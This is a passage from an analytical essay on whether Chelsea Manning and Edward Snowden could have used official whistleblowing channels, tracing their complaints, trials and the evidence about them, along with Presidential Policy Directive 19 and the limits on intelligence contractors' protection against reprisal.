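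The Farah files are a harder case, because they came from an investigation the military had already carried out. Manning had no complaint about the investigators. She thought their report explained the civilian deaths well, and she wanted the public to read it. The Iceland cable contained no obvious wrongdoing. She objected that the United States would not help a small country in a dispute with Britain and the Netherlands, which is clearly a policy disagreement.

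An internal complaint could not have achieved what Manning wanted from the war logs and the main collection of cables, which was for the public to see the whole record. An inspector general might have investigated a particular killing recorded in the logs, or a cable that showed a crime, but Manning did not pick out such documents and ask for an inquiry. She hoped the logs would start a debate about the role of the military and about foreign policy, and perhaps make society reconsider campaigns that ignored the people living among the fighting. When Lind suggested that she had acted on a disagreement with policy, Manning answered that "the lack of openness about the policies" had driven her.

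In her 2014 article, Manning traced that concern to her work in Iraq. One of her daily tasks was to summarise news coverage for the command, so she kept comparing what Americans read with the reports on her own screen. The briefings she received never showed more than 12 journalists attached to American units, in a country with 117,000 American troops. She proposed an independent board to decide which reporters could accompany the troops, and faster declassification of incident reports like those in the war logs. Protection from reprisal would not have brought about these changes to press access and secrecy rules, and no inspector general had the power to order them.

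### Motive and distress at the trial

Prosecutors rejected the idea that conscience drove Manning. In his closing argument, lead prosecutor Ashden Fein called her a traitor rather than a whistleblower and portrayed her as craving notoriety. The prosecution also argued that she began leaking in November 2009, within weeks of reaching Iraq, and was guided by a list of material WikiLeaks wanted. Her lawyer, David Coombs, described her as a young, naive soldier with good intentions.

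Manning's own statement partly supports the prosecution. She searched for documents on Iceland because people in the WikiLeaks chat were discussing its bank dispute, and she asked her contact whether the Guantánamo assessments would be useful before she took them. She admitted that the cables were the only files she was not "absolutely certain" were harmless to the United States, although she decided after some research that they were. But she insisted that nobody at WikiLeaks had pressed her for material. Her use of anonymising software and her request that WikiLeaks protect its source are hard to reconcile with a desire for fame.

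The defence did not claim that distress had left Manning unable to control her actions. A medical board had found no serious mental disease, and she told Lind that she had known she was breaking the law. Distress became important at sentencing, when defence witnesses described how she had struggled with her gender identity under the strain of deployment, while the army excluded transgender people. Coombs argued that her superiors had seen warning signs and failed to act. The day after her sentencing, Manning, whom the court knew as Bradley, announced that she was a woman.

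Her plea statement includes a milder version of the same account. She had no close friends in her section, and her roommate was uncomfortable with what he took to be her sexual orientation. The harder she tried to fit in, the more she seemed to lose her colleagues' respect. She talked online almost daily with her WikiLeaks contact and felt they were friends, though she later concluded that the conversations had meant less to him. This isolation probably made an internal complaint harder to pursue, though it does not make her concern for the detainees insincere. A senior sergeant in her section, David Adkins, had written memos about her behaviour, and the army removed her from the secure room on 8 May after an altercation. Officers could easily have dismissed a complaint from a soldier with that record, and she had a sympathetic listener outside the army.

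### Verdict, apology and commutation

The army arrested Manning in May 2010, after she confided in a hacker who reported her. On 30 July 2013 the military judge, Denise Lind, acquitted her of the most serious charge, aiding the enemy, and of leaking an airstrike video in late 2009, the charge on which the prosecution had based its claim that her leaks began that early. Lind convicted her on the other 20 counts, including six under the Espionage Act, which allows no public-interest defence.

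Two weeks later, before the judge passed sentence, Manning apologised for hurting people and the United States. She said her difficulties were not an excuse and told the court that she "should have worked more aggressively inside the system" (Manning, 2013, *Transcript*). A defendant facing decades in prison has a strong incentive to say this, so the apology is weak evidence of what she believed about internal channels in 2010.

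On 21 August Lind sentenced her to 35 years. Peralta, in *Chelsea Manning Says She Leaked Classified Info Out Of Love For Country*, calls hers the biggest leak of classified information in American history. President Barack Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017, and she left prison that May. ZNetwork's *We Cannot Wait for Change* quotes him as saying that she had stood trial, taken responsibility and served a tough sentence, and that her sentence was disproportionate to those other leakers had received. He chose not to pardon her, so the convictions stood.

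In her first interview after her release, with ABC, Manning criticised the official channels more harshly than she had in court. When asked why she had not gone up the chain of command, she said "the channels are there, but they don't work", as Good Morning America reported. Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, objected on the same network that she had not used any of the whistleblowing channels, according to Common Dreams (2017). Ledgett was right about the inspectors general and Congress, but he overlooked her visit to the operations centre. Her statement describes no other occasion when she raised a concern with an officer, and by then she had been sending files to WikiLeaks for a month.

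## Edward Snowden's disputed complaints inside the NSA

Manning conceded in court that she could name official alternatives but had not tried them. Edward Snowden, by contrast, says he objected repeatedly inside the NSA and nobody acted. The NSA has found one email in which he asked its lawyers a legal question, but it contains no complaint. The dispute is over whether he leaked after internal channels had failed him or bypassed them because he expected them to fail.

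Snowden objected to surveillance that the public knew nothing about. His documents revealed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk (who called whom and when, but not what they said). They also revealed a great deal about its operations abroad. In an interview with James Risen of the New York Times, reprinted in the Las Vegas Sun (2013), Snowden said that the secrecy troubled him more than any particular operation.

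### From the CIA to Hong Kong

Snowden's first known use of an official channel concerned a workplace dispute, not surveillance. He became a CIA employee in August 2006, aged 23, as an entry-level communications technician. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), a hostile account that draws on agency records, he complained to his managers about morale among the new technicians, surveyed his colleagues, and then emailed one of the ten most senior officials in the CIA about pay and overseas postings. His supervisors called him in for counselling. That November he asked the CIA's inspector general to protect him from "reprisal for speaking truth to power". An employee there replied within a day and suggested the ombudsman, who mediates between staff and managers. Snowden soon told the inspector general's office to disregard his request.

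The CIA then posted him to Geneva, where he received the reprimand that he says taught him not to trust the system. He told Risen that he had pushed for a promotion and got into a "petty e-mail spat" with a senior manager. Some months later, while writing his annual self-evaluation, he noticed that the CIA's personnel software was vulnerable to hacking. His boss advised him to drop the matter, but eventually let him demonstrate the flaw by adding harmless code to his evaluation. The senior manager was furious and put a critical comment in his file. Snowden considered complaining to the inspector general about reprisal, but could not remember whether he had. The House committee found no contact between him and that office after 2006.

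The committee describes the same incident as tampering. It says that Snowden manipulated the font in the review software, and that his supervisor recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour between October 2007 and April 2008. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who later received Snowden's documents, writes in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report* that Snowden had his supervisor's permission and changed only how the evaluation looked on screen. Both sides agree that he altered the display, but they differ over whether he was reporting a flaw.

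Mavanee Anderson, who worked with Snowden in Geneva, remembered him having "a crisis of conscience of sorts", Schmitt reported in the New York Times. The committee found no CIA record of an ethical objection, and the reprimand concerned software.

In 2009 Snowden left the CIA for a contractor that Dell was about to absorb and went to work at an NSA site in Japan. He told Gellman, in a Washington Post interview reprinted as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Snowden* (2013), that while there he had recommended requiring a second person's credentials before an administrator could perform risky operations, such as copying files to a removable drive. The NSA made this one of its main security measures after his leaks, but said it had no record of his suggestion.

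Dell moved Snowden to an NSA site in Hawaii in March 2012. In June he installed a software update that crashed servers at several sites, and a manager sent round a sarcastic email asking who was responsible. Snowden replied to everyone, copied an executive several levels higher, and accused the manager of "evasion and finger-pointing". On 22 June the official in charge of the contract told him that no contractor should criticise a government manager and that he should have gone to his site's management. Snowden apologised the following Monday.

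On 12 July, 20 days after the rebuke, Snowden began downloading NSA files in bulk. The committee presents this sequence as evidence of a grudge. Snowden wrote on Twitter that he had reported a critical problem to senior management and received a reprimand for it, which "doesn't say good things about going through 'proper channels' at NSA", according to The Washington Times (2016). The timing fits either reading, since a contractor reprimanded for copying in an executive may well conclude that a more serious complaint would go worse, or may simply be angry.

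| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2006 | Snowden asks the CIA's inspector general for help in a dispute with his supervisors |
| About 2008 | A CIA manager puts a critical comment in his file |
| 2009 | He begins working at the NSA as a contractor's employee, soon under Dell |
| 12 July 2012 | He begins mass downloads of NSA files |
| October 2012 | By his own account, he starts raising surveillance with colleagues and superiors |
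| December 2012 | He first contacts the journalist Glenn Greenwald |
| January 2013 | He contacts the film-maker Laura Poitras |
| Late March 2013 | He moves to the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton as an analyst |
| 5 April 2013 | He emails the NSA's Office of General Counsel |
| 8 April 2013 | A lawyer there answers |
| 15 May 2013 | He asks for two weeks' medical leave, and four days later flies to Hong Kong |
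| 5 June 2013 | The Guardian publishes the first story |
| 23 June 2013 | He flies to Moscow, facing charges of espionage and theft in the United States |

Snowden wrote the email almost nine months after the mass downloads began and four months after he first approached Greenwald, so it cannot have been an attempt to fix the problem before he turned to the press. It is unclear whether he had given journalists any documents by then. The conversations he describes having with colleagues started about three months after the downloads began.

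The dates also weaken Snowden's claim that his "breaking point" came in March 2013, when the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, gave Congress misleading testimony about surveillance. That testimony may have strengthened his resolve, but he had already been collecting files for eight months. He gave Risen another reason, a classified 2009 inspector general's report on the Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping, which led him to conclude that senior officials could break the law without punishment. He declined to tell Risen when he had read the report, so nobody can check whether he read it before he began downloading files.

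### The email of April 2013

In early April 2013 Snowden was in Maryland, training for his new job. One mandatory course covered United States Signals Intelligence Directive 18, the rules the NSA follows to protect the privacy of people in the United States. A page in the course ranked the authorities that govern the agency, with the Constitution first and federal statutes and presidential executive orders together on a single line below it.

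Snowden wrote to the Office of General Counsel through a form on its internal website. The NSA (2016) has published the whole exchange. He said the ranking seemed to imply that executive orders "have the same precedence as law", whereas he understood that a statute could override an order but not the reverse. He asked whether he was wrong, and whether Defense Department regulations ranked above those of the Director of National Intelligence.

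A lawyer replied on the next working day. She wrote that executive orders had the "force and effect of law", but he was correct that they could not override a statute. The two sets of regulations generally ranked equally, though the subject or date might put one above the other. She invited him to call if he wanted to discuss it further. He did not reply, and she later had no memory of him calling.

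Someone worried that the NSA was avoiding legal limits on surveillance might reasonably begin by asking, as Snowden did, whether an executive order can override a statute. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 restricts spying that affects Americans, while Executive Order 12333 governs much of the NSA's work overseas. According to VICE News, a Justice Department lawyer secretly argued in 2001 that FISA's limits might intrude on the President's constitutional powers. Snowden's documents later showed the NSA breaking into Google's systems abroad, which gave it a way round FISA.

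But Snowden did not mention any such practice, name a programme or allege a violation in his email, so the lawyer had nothing to investigate. She agreed with him on the only point he raised. The email would not have met the definition of an urgent concern or of any other protected disclosure described so far.

### What he says he told colleagues

Snowden gave his most detailed account to Gellman in December 2013. He said he began raising his misgivings in October 2012 with two superiors in the NSA's Technology Directorate, two more at the Hawaii base of its Threat Operations Center, and 15 other co-workers. He said he showed each of them BOUNDLESSINFORMANT, a tool that mapped how much data the NSA was collecting in each place, and that many were astonished to see that the agency collected more in the United States on Americans than in Russia on Russians. By his account, he kept asking colleagues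 until April 2013 what the public would do if this appeared on a front page. The NSA answered that it had interviewed his former supervisors and co-workers and found no evidence that he had raised such matters with anyone.

In March 2014 Snowden told the European Parliament that he had reported "clearly problematic programs to more than 10 distinct officials", none of whom acted. His earlier account to Gellman included only four superiors, so he must have been either counting some of the co-workers in it as officials or describing conversations it did not include.

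In May he went further in an interview with NBC. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that the NSA had copies of his emails to its lawyers and its "oversight and compliance folks" raising concerns about how it interpreted its legal authorities. This claim was easier to check than his account of conversations. The government released the April 2013 email the day after the broadcast and said it was the only relevant one it had found.

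*Snowden Correspondence with NSA OGC* (Bennett, 2014) reproduces Snowden's answers to the Washington Post, in which he called the release "incomplete." He said it left out his correspondence with a compliance office that believed a classified executive order could take precedence over an Act of Congress, as well as his concerns about the NSA breaking into the links that carry internet companies' data. No such correspondence has appeared in the records the NSA has released. Two years later, Snowden declined to answer detailed questions from VICE News, and his lawyer said he did not trust the NSA's selective releases.

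### What the VICE documents add

VICE News sued under the Freedom of Information Act and in June 2016 published more than 800 pages of internal NSA records. They show that officials were less certain in private than the agency was in public. In May 2014 the NSA's general counsel wanted assurance that Snowden had sent no other emails to his office. An official replied that the searches had been responsible and thorough, but that he could not give a 100 per cent guarantee. On the day Snowden's email was released, Robert Litt, the chief lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, at first doubted that it would "necessarily prove him a liar", because Snowden had arguably raised a question about legal authorities, but Litt changed his mind within two hours.

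The records also contain contacts that the NSA had not mentioned in public:

- In August 2012 Snowden, then a Dell administrator, helped a compliance official with a technical problem in a document template.
- The general counsel's staff had forwarded his April 2013 question to the compliance trainers, who sent it back for a lawyer to answer.
- He had gone in person to the desk of a compliance trainer. He was upset at failing a test on Section 702, the part of FISA that lets the NSA target foreigners abroad, and complained of trick questions.

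On 3 June 2014 a senior NSA official apologised to the agency's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, for telling him that the email was the only contact. The official still concluded that nothing matched Snowden's claims.

The trainer dated the visit to between 5 and 12 April 2013, within a week of the email. VICE News argues that the two contacts may have been part of one exchange, and doubts that a man about to leave with thousands of secret files would worry about failing an open-book test. The trainer's account is weakened by its late date, since the earliest written version in the records is from April 2014, a year after the visit. Even if Snowden used the test as a pretext, there is no record of what else he might have said.

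Susan Hennessey, who worked in the NSA general counsel's office at the time but not on Snowden, disputed the whole story in *VICE's Vice* (2016). She argues that the email was forwarded because of ordinary confusion about who should reply, and that the extra contacts had nothing to do with surveillance. She treats the officials' caution as a sign of honesty, because nobody can prove that no other message exists. She also asks Snowden to say whom he told, when and in what form. VICE News also had a potential conflict of interest, because Marcy Wheeler, who co-wrote its story, runs a blog that had received money from a foundation on whose board Snowden sat.

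Hennessey is right about the written evidence, since none of the released records contains a complaint about surveillance. Snowden could have made his claim much easier to test by naming the recipients to an investigator or a journalist.

The evidence about conversations is weaker on both sides. An NSA counterintelligence official reported in March 2014 that some co-workers remembered discussing the Constitution or internet privacy with Snowden. The official discounted these conversations because nobody recalled him mentioning a specific programme. The NSA's security staff accepted that "it remains possible that unrecorded verbal communication existed". Co-workers had good reason to be careful about what they admitted. One who had shared login details with Snowden lost his clearance and resigned, and anyone who admitted to remembering a warning would have had to explain why they had not passed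 it on.

The NSA also told a court that it had searched for a "concern" in the sense of worry or anxiety about its programmes, rather than a matter raised for discussion. Snowden's question about the front page could easily fall outside that definition, because it asked colleagues to imagine publicity and did not ask them to act. If the conversations took place, they show that he was testing opinion inside the agency, but a supervisor could have heard the question without realising that he meant it as a report of wrongdoing.

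### The House committee's report

The House Intelligence Committee unanimously adopted its report on Snowden in September 2016 and released a redacted version that December. It found no evidence that he had raised the legality or morality of surveillance with any oversight official. In the committee's press release, *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016), members described him as a disgruntled employee and not a principled whistleblower.

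The committee's method limited what it could establish about conversations. To avoid disturbing a future trial, its staff did not interview Snowden or anyone the Justice Department might call as a witness. They also did not interview his co-workers and supervisors, relying instead on intelligence officials who had read reports of interviews with them, so the committee received each recollection at third hand.

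The committee's findings on this point are also hard to reconcile. A co-worker from an early Dell posting remembered Snowden saying that the government had overreached on surveillance and had no legitimate claim to data on people's personal computers. But the committee later states that none of his co-workers recalled him raising concerns about legality or morality. Perhaps its staff distinguished between voicing an opinion and raising a concern. Another colleague, who had heard him defend Manning, recalled that Snowden had no qualms about the legality of the NSA's mission.

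The committee also dates Snowden's visit to the compliance trainer to June 2012, ten months earlier than the trainer did. That would mean he complained about the test before he began the downloads, whereas by the trainer's date he had been in touch with journalists for months.

Gellman's objections mostly concern the committee's charge that Snowden was a "serial exaggerator and fabricator". The committee said Snowden had left army training with shin splints, not broken legs, and had never obtained a high-school equivalency diploma. Gellman had seen an army diagnosis of stress fractures in both legs and state records showing that Snowden passed the equivalency test in 2004. The committee's full report included evidence supporting Gellman on both points, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). These errors damage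 the committee's credibility more than they support Snowden's account of his complaints, which Gellman's article does not try to prove. Gellman agrees with the committee that Snowden lied to his employer about needing treatment for epilepsy when he left for Hong Kong.

The committee was also judging a man who had accused it of failing. Just Security's *No More Snowdens?* faults the committee for not examining its own part in the affair and quotes a former member, Rush Holt, who wrote that most members saw their role as "enabling the intelligence agencies to operate unencumbered". emptywheel's *Why Is HPSCI's Snowden Report So Inexcusably Shitty?* relays Patrick Eddington's objection that the committee said Snowden could have brought his complaint to it, even though in 2012 it had blocked an attempt to extend whistleblower protection to intelligence contractors.

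### His reasons for not filing a complaint

Whatever he said to colleagues, Snowden does not claim to have filed a formal complaint about surveillance with an inspector general or a congressional committee. He has explained why in several interviews, and a better channel could have addressed some of his reasons more fully than others.

One reason he gave was fear of punishment. He told Risen that the Geneva reprimand had convinced him that working through the system led only to retribution. He also cited Drake's prosecution and NSA employees who had got into trouble for an email joke that embarrassed a senior official. He told the European Parliament that, as a contractor's employee, he had no protection from retaliation. The House committee disputed that he was unprotected but conceded that the 1998 Act did not explicitly prohibit reprisal.

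Snowden also expected a complaint to achieve nothing. He told Risen that his efforts "would have been buried forever" because "you have to report wrongdoing to those most responsible for it". He told Gellman that closed-door oversight by Congress and the surveillance court had become a "graveyard of judgment". When Gellman asked what entitled him to act, he answered that the chairs of the two intelligence committees had in effect elected him by failing to do their jobs. He would have needed a recipient who had not already approved the programmes, and protection from reprisal would not have given him one.

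Snowden said he wanted public debate, which no confidential channel could provide. "I wanted to give society a chance to determine if it should change itself," he told Gellman.

Snowden did not claim to be unaware of the channels, and the committee says he knew about them, but other people in his position might not have. According to VICE News, before the leaks the NSA's inspector general regularly sent all staff a notice inviting reports of waste, fraud, mismanagement and abuse of authority. A notice that expressly covered violations of law followed in spring 2014. That June an official in the same office admitted that it was not yet briefing new employees, although a draft statement for the White House said it was. In March 2014 even the NSA's outgoing director, General Keith Alexander, had to ask his deputy whether there was a procedure for contractors.

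### What a complaint could have achieved

If Snowden had gone to an inspector general early in 2012, before he downloaded anything, with evidence about the telephone records, the inspector general would have learned that judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which considers the government's requests in secret, had repeatedly approved the programme since 2006. The government had also briefed the intelligence committees. An inspector general who agreed with Snowden would have had to argue that those judges had misread the law, and could not have overruled them.

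Officials might have dismissed the complaint as a policy disagreement before it got even that far. The House committee's staff might have seen it that way. While discussing a law that protected defence contractors, they wrote that Snowden "disagreed with NSA surveillance programs on policy and constitutional grounds".

An inspector general could still have examined whether the NSA was obeying the court's conditions, or told Congress that the legal argument looked weak. Inspectors general were already correcting smaller problems of the kind Snowden raised in his email. According to VICE News, days before he arrived in Maryland for training, the NSA's inspector general had reissued a review of surveillance under Section 702. The review found that guidance on the agency's internal website cited a temporary law that had expired. An internal complaint could probably have changed the page in the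 training course, but stopping a programme that the agency's leaders, the court and the committees supported would have been much harder.

The intelligence committees had more power, since Congress could change the law or withhold money, but a complaint would have told them little they did not know. A spokesman for Senator Ron Wyden, a critic of the programme who sat on the Senate committee, told VICE News that agency leaders, inspectors general and the committees had all known about mass surveillance, and that the problem "was not fixed until it became public". Wyden himself had not been able to end the programme from inside, though he knew about it and had protection that no contractor had.

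Courts later disagreed about whether the bulk collection was lawful. In December 2013 Judge Richard Leon, in Washington, found that it was probably unconstitutional and called the NSA's capabilities "almost Orwellian". Another federal judge, in New York, upheld the programme 11 days later. In May 2015 an appeals court reversed the New York decision, holding that the law the government relied on had never authorised the collection, but did not decide whether it was constitutional. That August a different appeals court set Leon's order aside because the plaintiffs had not shown that the NSA had collected their records. In 2020 a third appeals court held that the programme had broken the law. Congress had already ended the bulk collection through a statute passed in June 2015.

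These rulings lend support to the view that Snowden should have complained internally. If federal judges thought the programme unlawful, his objection was more than a policy disagreement, and a careful inspector general might have found it credible. A new legal opinion from outside the NSA might have strengthened the case made by sceptics such as Wyden, or led the surveillance court to reconsider the programme.

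The rulings support Snowden's pessimism at least as strongly. According to the Democrat-Gazette, Leon's case could not have gone forward without the disclosures, because people cannot easily sue over surveillance they do not know about. The judges who ruled against the programme heard from both sides in public, while the surveillance court had approved it after hearing only from the government. Since judges disagreed even after full public argument, an inspector general working alone in 2012 would probably have deferred to the court that had already ruled. Wheeler similarly writes on emptywheel that some of what Snowden exposed might have been legally sustainable in secret, but turned out not to be "democratically sustainable".

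A complaint about operations overseas might have had better prospects. The NSA tapped internet companies' links abroad under an executive order, and the surveillance court had not approved it. Snowden alleged that the agency sometimes used that order to avoid reporting to Congress. If so, the committees may have lacked information that the 1998 procedure was meant to give them. He could have reported this with a handful of documents.

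The volume of material he took makes that alternative more attractive from the government's point of view. The House committee put the total at 1.5 million documents and said the vast majority had nothing to do with individual privacy. Gellman objects that officials only guessed at the number by assuming Snowden took everything he could reach. Even if the true number was lower, Snowden removed far more than he needed to explain his objections to the telephone programme or the tapping abroad. If an internal channel had led him to bring one well-documented complaint before July 2012, the NSA would have avoided most of its losses, even if surveillance had changed little.

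Probably no channel available in 2012 would have persuaded Snowden. An inspector general had already examined warrantless wiretapping and described it in detail in the 2009 report that Snowden says helped him decide to leak. The report remained classified, and he found it only because someone had left a copy on a system where it did not belong.

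## Presidential Policy Directive 19 and the contractors it left out

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 19 on 10 October 2012, three months after Snowden began downloading NSA files in bulk. It gave intelligence employees their first specific protection against reprisal and a procedure for reviewing reprisal complaints. After the leaks, Obama cited the directive as evidence that Snowden could have raised his concerns lawfully. But the directive does not mention contractor employees, and the agencies' deadline for setting up the review procedure fell seven weeks after Snowden flew to Hong Kong.

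Obama issued the directive because Congress had not acted. In 2012 the Senate unanimously supported whistleblower protection for intelligence staff as part of a bill to strengthen the Whistleblower Protection Act. POGO's *Does New Policy Protect Intelligence Whistleblowers?* reports that lawmakers later removed that protection to overcome objections from Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. Some of the directive's weaknesses arise because a president can tell agencies how to treat their staff, but only Congress can create a right to sue or give the Merit Systems Protection Board power over new kinds of cases.

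### Reprisal at work and through clearances

Part A of the directive, the White House's *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012), forbids officials to use their power over personnel decisions to punish an intelligence employee for a protected disclosure. The ban covers dismissal, demotion, transfer, a bad performance review, a pay cut, an order to undergo psychiatric testing and any significant change in duties. An employee in Thomas Drake's position could therefore challenge a loss of responsibilities. The directive also protects staff who help an inspector general with an audit, as Drake did, provided they do not unlawfully disclose classified information. It did not protect Drake himself because it excluded earlier personnel actions.

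Part B applies to every executive agency and forbids officials to deny or withdraw an employee's access to classified information as a reprisal. A ban that covered only dismissal and demotion would have been easy to evade, because almost all work at an intelligence agency requires a security clearance, and losing it can end a career without a dismissal.

Part A did not cover the FBI, the armed forces, or posts that an agency head had already designated as policy-making. Obama gave the Attorney General 180 days to assess the FBI's separate rules. The military exclusion meant that Part A would not have helped Manning. Agency heads could still dismiss people under special national security powers. To use most of these powers, the official who held them had to decide personally that ordinary procedures would endanger national security, and had to notify the inspector general promptly.

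The directive protects disclosures on much the same subjects as the general Act, from violations of law to dangers to public safety. An employee may report to a supervisor in the direct chain of command, the agency head, the agency's inspector general, the Director of National Intelligence, the inspector general for the whole intelligence community, or someone designated by any of them. Disclosures to Congress qualify only if the employee follows the urgent-concern procedure. Aftergood (2012) pointed out in *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, the day after Obama signed the directive, that it did not authorise disclosing classified information to the press.

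### Who decides a complaint of reprisal

An employee who suffers reprisal first complains within the agency. Its inspector general decides whether the personnel or clearance action violated the directive and may recommend a remedy. Remedies for a personnel action can include reinstatement, back pay, legal fees and compensatory damages. For a clearance action, the inspector general may recommend that the agency reconsider the employee's access. The agency head must "carefully consider" the findings but makes the decision.

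The Department of Defense's *DoD Implementation of Presidential Policy Directive 19* (2013) set the rules for the NSA. Its standard of proof favours the employee, since the evidence need only show that the disclosure was more likely than not a factor in the action against them. The complaint then succeeds unless clear and convincing evidence shows that the agency would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Managers can still answer, as those who suspended Drake did, that they knew nothing of the disclosure.

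The Defense Department's rules also deal with part of the conflict of interest. When the department's inspector general asks an agency's own inspector general to investigate, the investigator must be outside the supervisory chain of both the employee and the accused manager. The department's inspector general must approve the result, as well as any decision by the agency's inspector general not to investigate. This gives an NSA employee a reviewer outside the NSA, but still within the Defense Department.

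An employee who has exhausted the agency's process can request an external review by a panel of three inspectors general. The inspector general of the intelligence community chairs the panel and may refuse to convene it. The chair picks the other two members from the inspectors general of the CIA and six departments, excluding whoever conducted the original review. The panel has 180 days to complete its review and may rely on the written file alone.

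The panel can only recommend a remedy, which the agency head again has to consider carefully. The head has 90 days to tell the panel and the Director of National Intelligence what he or she has done. If the head fails to reply, the Director must inform the President, but a head who replies that the agency will do nothing has complied with the directive.

The directive also states that it creates no legally enforceable right, so an employee cannot ask a court to overrule the agency head or obtain binding orders like those available to civil servants under the general Act. An intelligence employee can win before both the agency's inspector general and the external panel and still not get the job back. But a panel's finding may embarrass an agency, because the inspector general of the intelligence community reports the recommendations and responses each year to the Director and, as appropriate,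 to congressional committees.

### Obama's claim about "other avenues"

On 9 August 2013, after Obama announced several surveillance reforms, a reporter asked whether the debate Snowden had started had changed the president's view of Snowden. According to the White House's *The President's News Conference* (2013), Obama replied that he did not think Snowden was a patriot. He said there were "other avenues available for somebody whose conscience was stirred", because "well before" the leaks he had signed an executive order (Directive 19) that gave the intelligence community whistleblower protection for the first time.

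Stephen Kohn, who ran the National Whistleblowers Center, told the Washington Post that Obama had "badly misled the American people". According to Nextgov's *Contractors who tell don't have same protections as feds*, the Post objected that the directive covered only federal employees and that agencies had 270 days to implement it.

The objection about coverage is strong but not quite conclusive. DeVine notes that the directive does not define "employee", the term it uses throughout. Its definition of access to classified information cites an older executive order on protecting such information in private industry. A lawyer for Snowden could have argued that this citation only made sense if Part B protected the clearances of contractor employees. The argument would not have helped with Part A, which protects only people "serving in an Intelligence Community Element" and does not address a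 private company firing its own staff.

In July 2013 the administration told POGO only that it was "evaluating the scope" of the protections for contractors. John Mahoney, a lawyer who led a national security practice, had said in June that the directive did not cover them, Dawkins reported for Federal News Radio. Mahoney still thought they should report to the recipients it listed, because the list was the clearest guide to lawful reporting. Snowden could hardly have relied on the directive before he left if lawyers and the White House could not say with confidence that it protected him.

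The 270 days ended on 7 July 2013, and each agency's review procedure covered only reprisals that took place after the agency had certified the procedure. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, applied its procedure for personnel actions from 8 July. By then Snowden had left the country and the Guardian had begun publishing his documents. The directive already banned reprisals, but even an NSA employee demoted that April for a protected disclosure could not have used the new review procedure.

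Staff may also have known little about the directive. Journalists wrote about it as soon as Obama signed it, but according to POGO the administration did not officially release it for several months. The Director of National Intelligence had a year, until October 2013, to issue policies for making employees aware of their protections. The directive came too late to prevent Snowden's first downloads, but it could still have influenced what he did with the files, because he had not yet contacted a journalist.

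A narrower version of Obama's claim is true, because the 1998 Act gave Snowden a lawful route by allowing contractor employees to take an urgent concern to Congress. A White House spokesman made this narrower claim when he said Snowden "could have lawfully raised his concerns without making unauthorized disclosures". Obama had also linked that route to protection against reprisal.

He would have had a better case if he had cited the 2010 ban on reprisal for complaints to the inspector general of the intelligence community. It was already in force, and DeVine reads it as covering contractor employees, but it was unclear how they could have enforced it against a private employer.

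Obama also argued at the news conference that the leaks had been unnecessary. He said he had already called for a review of surveillance and thought the country "would have gotten to the same place" without the leaks, though more slowly. Nobody can test this directly, but Senator Wyden's failure to end the telephone programme from inside suggests that an internal review would have needed public pressure to produce the same result.

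### Contractor rights from 2008 to 2018

Contractor employees at the NSA had stronger rights in 2008 than they had after Snowden's leaks. POGO's *Busting the Myth of Whistleblower Protections for IC Contractors* describes temporary provisions in the defence act for 2008 that allowed employees of all Defense Department contractors to take reprisal cases to a jury in federal court. A 2009 law gave similar protection to contractor employees, including some at the CIA, who were paid from that year's economic stimulus.

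The table shows the rights of intelligence contractors' employees over time. The 2008 entries on subjects and recipients are inferences from the current Defense Department statute.

| Measure | Persons covered | Subjects | Recipients | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2008 (temporary) | Employees of Defense Department contractors, including those at the NSA | Probably wrongdoing connected with a contract | Probably included members of Congress | Jury trial in a federal court |
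| Intelligence act for 2010 | Agency employees and, on DeVine's reading, contractor employees | Violations of law, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, public danger | Inspector general of the intelligence community | A general ban on reprisal, without a detailed procedure |
| Directive 19, October 2012 | Agency employees; no mention of contractors | Much the same | Supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence; Congress through the urgent-concern procedure | Reviews that end in recommendations |
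| Defence act for 2013, signed in January 2013 | Employees of other contractors, but not of intelligence contractors | None for intelligence contractors | None for intelligence contractors | None for intelligence contractors |
| Title VI of the intelligence act for 2014, passed in July 2014 | Agency employees | Much the same as the directive | Agency heads, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence, the intelligence committees and their members | The directive's protections in statute |
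| Section 110 of the surveillance act of January 2018 | Employees of contractors, subcontractors and grantees | Violations of federal law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, public danger | The same as Title VI | A ban on reprisal, but no new right to sue |

POGO counts only 25 lawsuits under the 2008 provision by the end of 2012, across all defence contractors. A council of inspectors general thought the protections had worked well enough that it proposed permanent ones for all government contractors. Senator Claire McCaskill put such a measure into the Senate's version of the defence act for 2013. But in the final text, negotiators from the two chambers exempted intelligence contractors and removed the rights those contractors' employees already had.

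Obama signed the act on 2 January 2013, four and a half months before Snowden left. POGO says in one passage that the older rights, which dated from 2008, ended in 2012, and in another that they had a "five-year lifespan". Congress also often postpones changes to contracting rules or applies them only to later contracts, so Snowden may still have had the 2008 rights in spring 2013.

The rights would probably not have covered Snowden's complaint about surveillance in any case. The present statute for defence contractors, as the National Law Review (2026) summarises it, covers violations of law and mismanagement only if they relate to a contract or grant. If the 2008 version had the same limits, it would have suited a complaint that a company was overcharging the NSA or building a system that did not work, like the complaint about Trailblazer. Snowden objected to how the government was using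 its own surveillance powers, with a court's approval. He could have argued that his employer's contract involved it in illegal surveillance, but he would have risked his job on an untested reading of the law.

His statement that he had no protection was therefore too broad, but close to the truth for the complaint he wanted to make.

Title VI turned much of Directive 19 into a statute in July 2014. DeVine says in one place that it covers contractors and in another that it has no provisions for them. Section 110 of Congress' *FISA Amendments Reauthorization Act of 2017* (2018) supports the second reading. It added a definition of "contractor employee" and a new ban on reprisals against such employees, and it stated that the word "employee" in the law on clearances included people who work for contractors. These additions would have been unnecessary if the earlier text had already covered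 them.

Section 110 also stated that contractor employees may report a colleague who shares classified information without authority. Nearly five years after Snowden's leaks, Congress had explicitly protected both contractor employees who raised concerns like his through an authorised channel and those who reported someone like him.

### The argument against court review

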